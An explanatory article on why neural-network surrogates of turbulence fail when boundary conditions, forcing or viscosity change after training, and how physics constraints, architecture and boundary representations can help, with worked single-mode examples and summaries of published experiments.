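# Why deep learning models of turbulence fail under new boundary conditions, forcings and parameters, and what physics constraints can repair

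## What a turbulence model learns and what can change after training

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fluid in which eddies of many sizes exist at once, as in the air behind a lorry, inside an engine or in the weather. Engineers and climate scientists predict it by solving the equations of fluid motion numerically, which often takes so much computation that they have to leave out detail. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks on the output of such simulations, hoping to predict new flows with much less computation. A network that replaces the numerical solver in predicting how a flow evolves is called a *surrogate*. Surrogates often do well on flows that resemble their training data, but they often fail when someone moves a wall, changes the force that drives the flow or lowers the viscosity. The explanation starts with where each of these enters the equations.

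### The equations and their inputs

For a fluid of constant density, such as water or air moving well below the speed of sound, the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations read

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} = \mathbf{f} + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} - \frac{\nabla p}{\rho} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x},t)$ is the velocity at each point and time, $p$ the pressure, $\rho$ the density, $\nu$ the viscosity and $\mathbf{f}$ an external force. The left side is the rate at which the velocity at a fixed point changes. The convection term $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}$ describes the flow carrying its own momentum. It is quadratic in velocity, which causes most of the difficulty of turbulence. The viscous term $\nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}$ represents internal friction, which evens out differences in velocity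 between neighbouring points and turns motion into heat. The force $\mathbf{f}$ adds energy, for instance through stirring, or through buoyancy in a heated fluid. The condition $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}=0$ means that as much fluid leaves any small volume as enters it. Pressure has no evolution equation of its own. It takes the values that keep this condition true everywhere at once, so a disturbance at one wall alters the pressure throughout the domain.

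Besides these equations, a solver needs the initial state $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x},0)$, the boundary conditions, the forcing $\mathbf{f}$ and the value of $\nu$ to compute a flow. Boundary conditions cover both the shape of the domain and what happens at its edges. For example, fluid sticks to a solid wall, enters an inlet at a given speed or, in the periodic boxes often used for convenience, leaves on one side and re-enters on the opposite side. Boundary conditions, forcing and physical parameters such as viscosity make up the *setting* of a simulation. The setting excludes the initial state because a steadily driven turbulent flow soon loses nearly all trace of it. The flow then moves among a set of typical states, its *attractor*, and the setting determines what those states look like.

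In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, proved that smooth three-dimensional solutions can blow up in finite time with no external force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports the result and its computer-checkable version. Surrogates fail for more ordinary reasons than blow-up. Their training data come from flows that a solver ran to completion, and many benchmark flows are two-dimensional, where such blow-up does not occur.

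### Reynolds number, cascade and chaos

The Reynolds number, $Re = UL/\nu$, compares convection with viscosity, where $U$ is a typical speed, $L$ a typical length and $\nu$ the kinematic viscosity. Writing the equations in units of $U$ and $L$ replaces the viscosity with $1/Re$. Oil in a wide pipe and water in a narrow one therefore flow alike if the pipes have the same shape and the Reynolds numbers are equal. At low $Re$ viscosity damps disturbances and the flow stays orderly, while at high $Re$ convection dominates and the flow becomes turbulent.

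Forcing usually stirs a fluid at large scales. In three dimensions, large eddies then break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity converts their motion into heat. This transfer of energy to smaller scales is called the energy cascade, and the conversion to heat is called dissipation. Between the stirring scale and the dissipation scale, the energy spectrum follows the standard scaling $E(k)\sim\varepsilon^{2/3}k^{-5/3}$ (Duraisamy, 2026, *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*), where $k$ is the wavenumber (large $k$ means small eddies) and $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which energy passes to smaller scales. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eddy size grows with the Reynolds number as $Re^{3/4}$.

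That exponent determines how much computing a simulation needs. A grid fine enough for the smallest eddies needs about $Re^{3/4}$ points in each of three directions, and the number of time steps grows in the same proportion, so the total computation grows as $Re^3$. *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (Kochkov, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that a tenfold rise in $Re$ therefore requires a thousand times as much computing. For an aircraft wing two metres from front to back, the paper estimates that the smallest eddies measure around a millionth of a metre.

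The cascade also keeps producing small eddies. Heat spreading through a metal plate gets smoother with time, so an approximation that blurs fine detail loses less and less. Turbulence regenerates the detail, so a model that blurs it repeats the error at every step. In two-dimensional turbulence, energy instead moves toward larger scales, while thin filaments of vorticity (local spin) carry the fine structure. Much of the machine-learning literature uses two-dimensional flow because simulating it takes less computation, but success there does not necessarily carry over to three dimensions.

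Turbulence is also chaotic. Two almost identical states separate roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, and $1/\lambda$ is the Lyapunov time, the natural unit of time for judging a forecast. Duraisamy puts the doubling time of errors in atmospheric models at two to three days, so a ten-day weather forecast covers only three to five doublings. Past some horizon, neither a solver nor a surrogate can follow the individual eddies from an imperfectly measured start, but both can still get the statistics right, such as the average flow and the energy at each scale. Duraisamy warns against confusing statistical accuracy with forecasting skill, since a model may reproduce the statistics of an attractor and have no skill in predicting where on it the flow will go next.

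### What solvers leave out, and where a network can go

Direct numerical simulation (DNS) resolves every eddy and pays the full price. Large-eddy simulation (LES) solves for a locally averaged velocity $\overline{\mathbf{u}}$, which a much coarser grid can hold. The averaging has a cost of its own, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. The difference,

$$\boldsymbol{\tau} = \overline{\mathbf{u}\otimes\mathbf{u}} - \overline{\mathbf{u}}\otimes\overline{\mathbf{u}},$$

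appears in the averaged equations as an extra stress, and it depends on exactly the eddies that the averaging removed. A *closure* is a formula that estimates this stress from what remains. Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) goes further and solves only for the mean flow, so its closure has to stand for all of the turbulence. In return RANS saves more than ten orders of magnitude in computation, by the estimate in *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (2026). It remains a predominant method in industry, according to *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (2026), where the remedy listed for traditional closures that do not carry over is to recalibrate their parameters across various applications. Trouble with new settings is thus older than neural networks.

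A network can supply the closure while a conventional solver does everything else, replace the solver outright, or correct the errors of a solver running on a grid that is too coarse. Kochkov and colleagues, who sorted the field this way, judged that pure replacements can be extremely fast but have difficulty conserving momentum and keeping the flow incompressible, and perform worse under forcing not seen in training. They chose to correct a coarse solver. In two-dimensional turbulence, their method was as accurate as conventional solvers on grids eight to ten times finer in each direction, ran 40 to 80 times faster than those solvers, and kept working under forcings and Reynolds numbers outside its training data.

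How a model responds to a new setting depends largely on how that setting enters the computation. A solver takes the walls, $\mathbf{f}$ and $\nu$ as explicit inputs, so changing one of them changes the corresponding term or boundary condition. A network that replaces the solver has only its own inputs and what it learned from the training runs. A learned closure is an intermediate case because the solver around it still receives the new wall or viscosity, but the learned relation between mean flow and stress may no longer hold there.

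### Two common networks and how they learn

The Fourier neural operator (FNO) became a standard surrogate after Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, introduced it. Each layer decomposes its input field $v$ into waves with a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, multiplies the longest waves by learned weights $R$, discards the rest and transforms back. It then adds a learned pointwise transformation $W$ and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

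$$v \;\mapsto\; \sigma\!\left(Wv + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R\cdot\mathcal{F}v\big)\right).$$

Li and colleagues stacked four such layers and kept 12 wavenumbers per direction in their two-dimensional experiments. Shorter waves can still appear in the output, because $\sigma$ and the final layers create them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) explains that every wave spans the whole domain, so one layer can connect distant points that an ordinary convolutional network would need many layers to link.

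The U-Net, which came to fluid mechanics from image processing, is such a convolutional network. It slides small learned filters across the grid, using the same weights everywhere. It coarsens the field several times so that the filters cover larger regions, then refines it. Skip connections copy fine detail from the coarsening half to the refining half.

Training usually adjusts the weights to minimise the squared difference between prediction and simulation, averaged over the training set. When several outcomes are compatible with one input, this objective favours their average, the conditional mean. Most surrogates then forecast far ahead through a *rollout*, using each prediction as the input for the next. Because the network was trained on true states but now receives its own slightly wrong predictions, the input distribution shifts even when nothing about the flow has changed.

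The usual score is the relative $L^2$ error, $\|\hat{\mathbf{u}}-\mathbf{u}\|/\|\mathbf{u}\|$, which is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the true field. Duraisamy cautions that a low value can hide badly wrong physics. For example, if the $k^{-5/3}$ law holds at every scale in a flow whose smallest eddies are ten thousand times smaller than its largest, eddies below a thousandth of the largest size hold under 1% of the kinetic energy but account for about 95% of the dissipation, which weights each scale by $k^2$. A velocity prediction that lacked all of these small eddies but was otherwise exact would have a relative $L^2$ error of only about 9%. Networks trained by gradient descent also learn this fine structure most slowly, a tendency called spectral bias.

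In the FNO paper's benchmark, networks learned to predict two-dimensional flow in a periodic box from its vorticity over the first ten time units. Li and colleagues started each simulation from a random vorticity field but used the same fixed sinusoidal forcing throughout. With $\nu = 10^{-3}$ and 1,000 training runs, the best FNO had a relative error of 0.9% and the U-Net 2.5%. At $\nu = 10^{-4}$, the errors were 16% and 21% with the same number of runs, and about 8% and 12% with ten times as many. At $\nu = 10^{-5}$, they were 16% and 20%. These errors understate how much harder the less viscous flows are to predict, because Li and colleagues shortened the final time from 50 units to 30 and then to 20 as the flow became more chaotic. On a 256 × 256 grid, the FNO took 0.005 seconds per prediction, compared with 2.2 seconds for the solver.

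Li and colleagues described neural operators as learning "an entire family of PDEs" (partial differential equations). In this experiment, the members of that family differed only in their initial conditions. The box and the forcing $\mathbf{f}$ were fixed, each score is for a single viscosity $\nu$, and the network received neither $\mathbf{f}$ nor $\nu$ as input. The FNO's much-cited ability to train on a 64 × 64 grid and predict on a 256 × 256 one applies to the same flow on a finer grid.

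### Physics-guided deep learning

Physics-guided deep learning tries to improve models by building in physical knowledge. *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Yu, 2021) surveys these attempts. Wang and Yu explain that networks learn statistical patterns in the training data and so suffer from *distribution shift*, a mismatch between training and test cases. In dynamical systems, they say, such shifts arise from changes in external forces and boundary conditions as well as from the dynamics itself. They add that turbulence models trained with fixed boundaries and initial conditions often fail on flows with different characteristics.

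Wang and Yu sorted the remedies into four families. The first adds a penalty to the training loss for predictions that violate an equation or a conservation law. Such soft constraints are easy to add, but nothing enforces them on new data, and in turbulence too strong a penalty can smooth away small eddies. The second builds the physics into the architecture. Their main example, TF-Net, uses a separate encoder for each of three ranges of eddy size, imitating the way engineers combine RANS with LES. Designs like this can impose hard constraints, which hold by construction, but a badly chosen one limits what the network can represent. The third family, hybrid models, couples a network to a numerical solver or another physics-based model, with the risk that the physics ends up contributing little to the prediction. The fourth uses symmetry. For example, the laws of fluid motion have no preferred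 direction, so a network can be designed to rotate its output when its input is rotated (equivariance).

Wang and Yu expected large benefits from physics constraints, including "guaranteed improvement in generalization to unknown environments". They reasoned that the laws of physics stay the same from one system to the next, so a network that respects them should generalise across systems. The premise is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Because $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}=0$ holds in a duct, over a hill and at every viscosity, enforcing it gives a network no information about which of these flows it is predicting. The firmest guarantee in the survey is only that an equivariant network generalises across the transformations in its symmetry group. For anything broader, Wang and Yu conceded that the available theoretical bounds are sometimes too loose to be informative. Three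 years later Yu and Wang (2024), in *Learning dynamical systems from data*, still counted predictions that disobey physical laws among the weaknesses of deep learning. A constraint can be worth having just to prevent such predictions, but it helps at a new setting only as far as it supplies information about that setting that the training data did not.

Test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data are *in-distribution*, and cases from a different one are *out-of-distribution*. A new random starting field is normally in-distribution, while a new wall, force or viscosity is out-of-distribution unless the training data varied it. Real tests often change several things together. *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tests learned RANS closures on periodic hills, a square duct and a wall-mounted hump, with new geometries and new Reynolds numbers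 in one benchmark. When Kochkov and colleagues switched off the forcing, the eddies merged and grew as the flow decayed, so the Reynolds number drifted as well. The table groups the changes by where they enter the equations.

| What changes | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x},0)$ | Li and colleagues tested their networks on 200 new starting fields from the same random distribution |
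| Boundary or shape | The domain and the conditions at its edge | In *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows*, a closure trained on a square duct goes to periodic hills |
| Forcing | $\mathbf{f}$ | Kochkov and colleagues took a model trained on steadily stirred flow to turbulence that decays unforced |
| Viscosity | $\nu$, and with it $Re$ | Kochkov and colleagues ran a model trained at $Re = 1000$ at a higher Reynolds number |

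## What training at one setting leaves undetermined

Li and colleagues trained each of their Fourier neural operators at one viscosity, with one force, in one periodic box. Let $\Phi(\mathbf{u}, s)$ be the exact one-step rule of a flow, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the current state and $s$ the setting. A dataset like theirs contains $\Phi(\mathbf{u}, s_0)$ for thousands of states but only one setting $s_0$. For any function $h(\mathbf{u}, s)$ that is zero at $s_0$, the model $\Phi + h$ fits the data as well as $\Phi$ does, because the training loss measures errors only on the samples, which are all at $s_0$. There are infinitely many such $h$, and most of them make the model wrong when the setting changes. Shikhman (2026), in *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, makes this argument about boundary conditions and calls the problem non-identifiability.

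### One Fourier mode in full

A single wave is enough to see the problem in numbers. Without convection and pressure, each Fourier mode of a flow evolves independently, and its amplitude $u$ obeys

$$u' = -ru + f, \qquad r = \nu k^2,$$

where $f$ is the force on that mode. Between two walls a distance $L$ apart, the slowest-decaying wave has $k = \pi/L$, so moving the walls apart lowers $r$ just as lowering the viscosity does. Over a time step $\Delta t$ the exact solution is

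$$u \;\mapsto\; e^{-r\Delta t}\,u + \frac{f}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r\Delta t}\right).$$

With $r = 1$, $f = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, this becomes $u \mapsto 0.9048u + 0.0952$. With repeated steps, $u$ converges to $f/r = 1$.

A network trained on many such steps from many starting values, always with $r = f = 1$, can reach zero error by storing the two constants. If the force is then doubled, the exact next value from $u = 1$ is 1.095, while the stored constants give 1, an error of 8.7%. The true amplitude then climbs to 2 and the prediction stays at 1, so the long-run error is 50%. Halving $r$ instead, with $f = 1$, changes both constants, to 0.9512 and 0.0975. The exact next value from $u = 1$ is then 1.049, and the one-step error is 4.7%. The long-run error is still 50%, because $f/r$ is again 2.

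A second network might compute $e^{-0.1r}$ and $(f/r)(1-e^{-0.1r})$ from $r$ and $f$. Its training loss would also be zero, and it would be right at every setting. A third might use $0.9048u + 0.0952f^2$. It also takes the force as an input and fits the training data perfectly, but when the force doubles it settles at 4 instead of the correct value, 2. If an input's value never changes in training, adding that input to the network does not determine how the output should depend on it.

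If every training run had already settled at $u = 1$, the data would constrain the model even less, and any two constants that add up to 1 would fit. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, calculate exactly how much remains undetermined in a linear system of $n$ variables. The starting state and the input confine the system to a subspace of dimension $k$. All systems that fit a sufficiently varied run agree within that subspace, but $n(n-k)$ numbers describing the dynamics outside it can take any value. With ten variables and a five-dimensional subspace, 50 numbers remain free. A longer run from the same start does not reduce that count, but a new experiment does if it moves the system in directions outside the subspace.

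### Why more data or a larger network does not help

Overfitting and approximation error are better-known failures that look similar in a model's predictions. An overfitted model has matched chance features of its training samples, so it does worse on new samples from the same setting. More samples usually fix this. Approximation error occurs when the network cannot represent the true rule closely enough, and a larger network can reduce it.

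Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ with a small ReLU network, whose output consists of straight pieces joined at bends. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly by improving where the bends went, since the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. But all of that improvement was inside the range of the training data. Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, trained ten networks from different random starting weights on noiseless data. The networks agreed inside the training region and disagreed outside it, and widening the region only moved the place where they began to disagree. They had enough capacity to match the data, so neither noise nor a lack of capacity explains the disagreement.

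A test set from the training setting can reveal overfitting and approximation error, but all the competing models pass it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) described the general problem, calling a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on the training distribution. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) concluded in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, in-distribution accuracy cannot identify the model that will work out of distribution.

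*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) also proves a limit for systems with more than one attractor. If the training runs all end up at one attractor and the models are flexible enough, infinitely many models reproduce those runs perfectly but have an error above some fixed bound elsewhere. In experiments on the Duffing oscillator, a simple system with two resting states, no amount of data from one side was enough to learn the whole system, but a small amount from both sides was. The theorem is about unvisited states of a single system. The same reasoning applies to viscosity if one treats it as an extra state variable that never changes, since a run at one viscosity never visits another.

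Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) found in *PDEInvBench* that, on a fixed computing budget, adding starting states for each parameter value improved accuracy more than widening parameter coverage. Their networks estimated parameters such as viscosity from a flow, which is the reverse of predicting a flow from its parameters. Their training sets also already spanned many parameter values, so the result concerns how to divide a budget once the setting varies, not whether training at a single setting is enough.

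### When the setting varies but the model does not receive it

Varying the setting in training is not enough if the model has no way to tell which setting it is in. Let $X$ be what the model receives, $Y$ the true next state, $g(X)$ the prediction and $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ the conditional mean. Writing $Y - g$ as $(Y - m) + (m - g)$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|Y - g(X)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|Y - m(X)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|m(X) - g(X)\|^2.$$

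The cross term vanishes because, for any given $X$, the difference $m - g$ is constant and $Y - m$ averages to zero. The model affects only the last term, which is smallest when $g = m$, so squared-error training favours the conditional mean.

Suppose the single mode has $r = 1$, with $f = 1$ in half the training runs and $f = 2$ in the other half. If $u$ gives no information about the force, the best one-step prediction is $0.9048u + 0.1427$. Applied repeatedly, it settles at 1.5, which is 50% too high for the first group and 25% too low for the second. If $r$ is hidden instead, with $f = 1$ and $r$ equally often 1 and 0.5, the true amplitudes settle at 1 and 2, but the averaged step settles at 1.34 rather than at their mean of 1.5.

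In turbulence, the average of several possible eddy patterns is smoother than any of them and generally does not satisfy the Navier–Stokes equations, because the equations are nonlinear. LES and RANS need a closure for the same reason. Shikhman observed this averaging in a simpler problem, the Poisson equation, where a Fourier neural operator without boundary inputs returned nearly the mean solution over the training boundaries.

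A hidden setting that varies in the training data keeps the term $\mathbb{E}\|Y - m\|^2$ above zero, so the training error has a minimum that a larger network cannot lower. In the example with hidden $f$, this minimum is a root-mean-square error of about 0.048 per step. Giving the network past frames can lower it, since two successive values of $u$ reveal $f$. A setting that never varied has no such effect, and the training error can fall to zero.

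### The parameter-shift experiments of 2020

Wang, Maddix and colleagues noticed that epidemic models forecast COVID-19 infections better than deep learning did, and then tested parameter changes on small systems of equations in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems* (2020). They distinguished shifts in the data domain, where the observed values leave the training range, from shifts in the parameter domain, where the equations' constants leave it. In one data-domain test, shifting sine curves up by 1 raised the error of a recurrent network (Seq2Seq) from 0.012 to 1.242.

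For the parameter tests, Wang and colleagues simulated 6,000 series from each of three systems: Lotka–Volterra (competing species), FitzHugh–Nagumo (the voltage of a nerve cell) and SEIR (an epidemic). The networks received the start of a series and predicted the rest. In FitzHugh–Nagumo, the parameter $c$ lay between 1.5 and 5 in training and between 0.5 and 1.5 in the out-of-distribution test. The series were normalised so that their values stayed in the same range in both. The comparison model, AutoODE, is given the equations, fits the unknown constants to the observed part of each series and integrates forward. The table gives root-mean-square errors, first for parameters inside the training range and then for those outside it.

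| Model | Lotka–Volterra | FitzHugh–Nagumo | SEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 0.050 → 0.215 | 0.093 → 0.738 | 1.12 → 4.14 |
| Fully connected network | 0.078 → 0.227 | 0.057 → 0.402 | 1.04 → 3.20 |
| Transformer | 0.074 → 0.231 | 0.102 → 0.548 | 1.09 → 4.23 |
| NeuralODE | 0.091 → 0.196 | 0.163 → 0.689 | 1.25 → 3.27 |
| AutoODE | 0.057 → 0.054 | 0.059 → 0.058 | 0.89 → 0.91 |

The networks' errors grew by a factor of two to eight. Inside the training range, several of the networks were about as accurate as AutoODE, and the fully connected network was slightly more accurate on FitzHugh–Nagumo. AutoODE's steady errors suggest that the new ranges were not inherently harder. But the comparison favored AutoODE, which had the correct equations and was refitted to every test series. It therefore used data from the new setting, while the networks' weights stayed fixed after training.

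Knowing the form of the equations still helps. Someone who knows that $u' = -ru + f$ can work out $r$ from one run at one force and then predict the effect of any other force. Göring and colleagues proved a similar result for systems with several attractors. They showed that if a model's library contains the right terms, a single run can determine the behaviour everywhere, apart from certain exceptional runs. Rowan compared four kinds of model on a steady reaction–diffusion equation. Fitting the coefficients of the known equation extrapolated well, and so did picking terms from a library that included the right ones. A neural operator did not extrapolate well, and a model that solved a differential equation whose terms were a neural network did worse still.

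Rowan concludes that a model generalises only if it has the same mathematical form as the system behind the data and the data determine its parameters, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to prove this. Rocha and colleagues assert much the same as a general criterion. The claim is hard to dispute for exact prediction at every setting, but useful accuracy over a limited range requires less. Kochkov and colleagues' learned correction to a coarse solver kept working at new forcings and Reynolds numbers, presumably without having found the exact form of the missing terms.

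### How far architecture narrows the choice

Training might still favour the right model among those that fit the data, because the architecture, starting weights and optimiser all make some of these models more likely to be learned than others.

When several models fit the same runs, assumptions about units or form determine which one training produces, sometimes by accident. Suppose $au + bf + c$ is fitted to the single mode by gradient descent, starting from $b = c = 0$, with $f = 1$ throughout. The loss depends on $b$ and $c$ only through their sum, so both receive identical updates and each ends at 0.0476, half of the required 0.0952. When the force doubles, this model settles at 1.5, halfway between the value it learned in training, 1, and the correct value, 2. If the same force is recorded in smaller units, as 10 instead of 1, the same procedure makes $bf$ supply 99% of the required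 total, and the model settles at 1.99 when the force doubles. Removing $c$, on the grounds that no force means no push, gives a third model that fits the same runs and settles at exactly 2.

Even when the training data vary, a network's architecture limits how well it can extrapolate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the training range, so they can follow only targets that are nearly linear there. At a given $r$, the one-mode step is linear in $f$, so a network trained over a range of forces could extrapolate to stronger ones. But the step depends exponentially on $r$, so the same network's error would grow as $r$ moved outside the training range.

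Training can also favour solutions that generalise worse. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had correctly learned both sides of the Duffing oscillator and continued training them on only one side. The error on the omitted side rose about twentyfold, while the error on the retained side hardly changed.

The best evidence that architecture affects what a model learns comes from planetary orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that predicted orbits accurately in unfamiliar solar systems. When they fine-tuned it to output gravitational forces, the forces followed a nonsensical law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the number of past positions a transformer receives changes what it learns from orbit data. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse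 almost perfectly. With two, it encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999, against 0.9 with the long history). The long-history network made better predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would have rejected the one that encoded the force more accurately.

Liu and colleagues speculate that learning forces lets a model handle radically new cases, but they did not test this. They also gave the sun the same pull in every simulation, and two positions of a planet are not enough to infer a different pull. If the sun were heavier, the force-based network would still apply the old force.

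## New boundary conditions and new shapes

In most turbulence datasets, the walls are in the same place in every example. Moving a wall changes the flow far away from it as well as next to it.

### How a wall affects the whole flow

Taking the divergence of the momentum equation removes the time derivative and the viscous term, because $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}=0$, and leaves a Poisson equation for the pressure:

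$$\nabla^2 p = \rho\,\nabla\cdot\big(\mathbf{f} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}\big).$$

At a solid wall at rest, the momentum equation sets the pressure gradient perpendicular to the wall, $\partial p/\partial n = \rho\,\mathbf{n}\cdot(\nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{f})$, where $\mathbf{n}$ is the unit normal. The pressure at any point is then a weighted sum of the right-hand side of the pressure Poisson equation over the whole domain, plus a contribution from every piece of wall. The weights depend on the shape of the domain, so moving one wall changes all of them.

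Flow over periodic hills, a standard test with a row of identical hills along the floor of a channel, illustrates the size of the effect. *A hybrid framework integrating physics-informed neural operators with conventional methods for turbulence* (2026) describes a version in which the channel is 3.036 hill heights tall. The fluid therefore passes the crest through a gap of 2.036 hill heights, where its mean speed must be 49% higher than over the flat floor. A taller hill would speed up the fluid across the whole gap.

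Walls also create thin layers. Fluid sticks to a solid surface, so its speed rises from zero to that of the surrounding flow over a short distance. While fluid moving at speed $U$ passes a body of length $L$, friction spreads outward by roughly $\sqrt{\nu L/U}$, which is $L/\sqrt{Re}$. At a Reynolds number of 10,000 this layer is about 1% as thick as the body is long. The steep change in speed across it amounts to strong vorticity $\omega$, which in two dimensions obeys

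$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\omega = \nu\nabla^2\omega + \nabla\times\mathbf{f}.$$

In this equation, only a force with a curl can create vorticity in the interior. When a body sits in a uniform stream, all the vorticity in its wake therefore comes from its surface. Where the pressure rises along the surface, the slow fluid next to it stops and reverses, and the layer separates and carries its vorticity into the wake. A sharp corner usually fixes the separation point. On a smooth surface, that point depends on the pressure, which depends on the rest of the body's shape. A network trained in a periodic box has no examples of vorticity created at a surface or of separation.

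A boundary's influence can also take time to reach the interior. In pure diffusion or wave motion, a short forecast may be accurate in the middle of the domain even if the model has the boundary wrong. In elliptic equations such as Poisson's, the solution at every point depends on the entire boundary at once. *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (Mousavi, Mishra and De Lorenzis, 2026) uses elliptic equations as the worst case for this reason. In incompressible flow, the pressure responds to the boundary immediately and the vorticity responds later.

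### Ways to represent a boundary

A convolutional filter at the edge of the grid needs values from beyond it, which padding supplies. Copying values from the opposite side makes the box periodic, and the usual alternative is to fill in zeros. Padding builds the boundary type into the program, so the model does not receive it as an input. Someone could change the padding rule after training, but the learned weights would still contain nothing about how fluid behaves at a wall. The FNO has a similar problem because its Fourier transform treats every field as periodic.

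A mask is an extra input channel with ones in the boundary cells and zeros elsewhere. It gives the location of a boundary but not the condition there. In *Learned Coarse Models for Efficient Turbulence Simulation* (2022), Stachenfeld, Fielding and colleagues used a mask for a flow with periodic sides and a fixed condition at the top and bottom. They left the boundary cells out of the training loss and overwrote them with the true values at every step of a rollout, which kept the boundary correct. But the mask marked the same top and bottom every time, so the model had no training examples of how the flow responds to a different boundary.

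More channels can hold the boundary values, such as the speed at an inlet, with zeros in the interior. Mousavi and colleagues call this a zero extension and add a mask to distinguish real zeros from filler. The boundary's share of the cells shrinks on finer grids, from 6% at 64 × 64 to 1.6% at 256 × 256. A Fourier layer's longest waves average over the whole grid, so the boundary's contribution to them also falls about fourfold, even though the physical problem is the same. Unless the channels are rescaled, an FNO that receives its boundaries this way should lose much of its ability to predict on finer grids than it trained on.

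BOON, a 2023 method, modifies the operator's kernel so that the output satisfies the boundary condition exactly. Mousavi and colleagues point out that this improved accuracy over the whole domain only marginally, and they suspect that the test solutions depended little on their boundaries. They make a related objection to PENN, a graph network tested on incompressible flow. The inlet, outlet and walls were in the same places in every sample, so a network could infer the conditions without receiving them as input.

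The remaining option is to spread the boundary data through the domain before they enter the main network. A harmonic extension solves $\nabla^2\psi = 0$ inside the domain, with $\psi$ equal to the boundary data at the edge. *A Learning-based Domain Decomposition Method* (2025) instead computes a weighted integral of the boundary data at each interior point. Mousavi and colleagues trained attention layers to spread the data, so the result at each interior point depends on all the boundary points, with learned weights.

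Mousavi and colleagues tested these extensions on 18 datasets of Poisson and elasticity problems, with up to eight boundary segments of random size, position and type. On the Poisson problems, the harmonic extension consistently gave the lowest errors. This is almost guaranteed when the edge values are prescribed, because the solution of $-\nabla^2 u = f$ splits exactly into $\psi + w$, where the harmonic extension $\psi$ contains the boundary's entire contribution and $w$ is zero on the boundary and depends only on $f$. The Navier–Stokes equations allow no such split, since the convection term multiplies $\psi$ and $w$ together. The learned extension avoids solving an extra equation for every case, but its weights come from the training boundaries, so it moves the problem of unfamiliar boundaries from the main network into the extension. The geometry was also fixed within each dataset, so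 the scores measure accuracy under new boundary conditions on a shape already seen in training.

### A Poisson experiment with two sets of boundaries

Shikhman provides the cleanest measurement of error under boundary conditions unlike those in training. He trained FNOs to solve $-\nabla^2 u = f$ on a square, with prescribed values (Dirichlet conditions) on the left and bottom edges and prescribed slopes (Neumann conditions) on the other two. All four boundary functions were random smooth curves, with no offset in set A. For set B, he raised the prescribed values by 0.6 and the slopes by 0.2, and increased the amplitude of the slopes from 0.5 to 0.8. The equation, the 64 × 64 grid and the distribution of $f$ stayed the same. The table gives relative $L^2$ errors.

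| Network | Tested on set A | Tested on set B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on set A | 0.078 | 0.489 |
| Trained on set B | 0.601 | 0.102 |
| Trained on set A without boundary input | 0.999 | 1.001 |

Swapping the boundaries multiplied each network's error by about six, even though both networks received the full boundary data in extra channels. The network without boundary input had an error of about 1, the same as predicting zero everywhere, because the curves in set A average to zero and the mean solution over them keeps only the small part due to $f$.

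Shikhman also shifted the edge values alone, by constants $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the error grew smoothly in both directions. Yet this change needs no new data at all. If $u$ solves the problem with edge values $g$, then

$$-\nabla^2(u+\delta) = f, \qquad u+\delta = g+\delta \ \text{ on the Dirichlet edges}, \qquad \frac{\partial(u+\delta)}{\partial n} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial n} \ \text{ on the others,}$$

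because the derivatives of a constant vanish. The exact solution simply moves up by $\delta$. Someone who knows this can subtract the mean of $g$ before running the network and add it back afterwards:

$$u = \bar{g} + N(f,\; g-\bar{g},\; h),$$

where $N$ is the network and $h$ the prescribed slopes. The corrected model is as accurate at $\delta = 1$ as at $\delta = 0$.

Because the equation is linear, the solution for any weighted sum of two sets of inputs is the weighted sum of the two solutions. A model that is linear by construction, and correct on enough different training samples, is therefore also correct at larger amplitudes than those it trained on. A suitable architecture would have prevented most of the failure here, although Shikhman argues that the architecture is not to blame.

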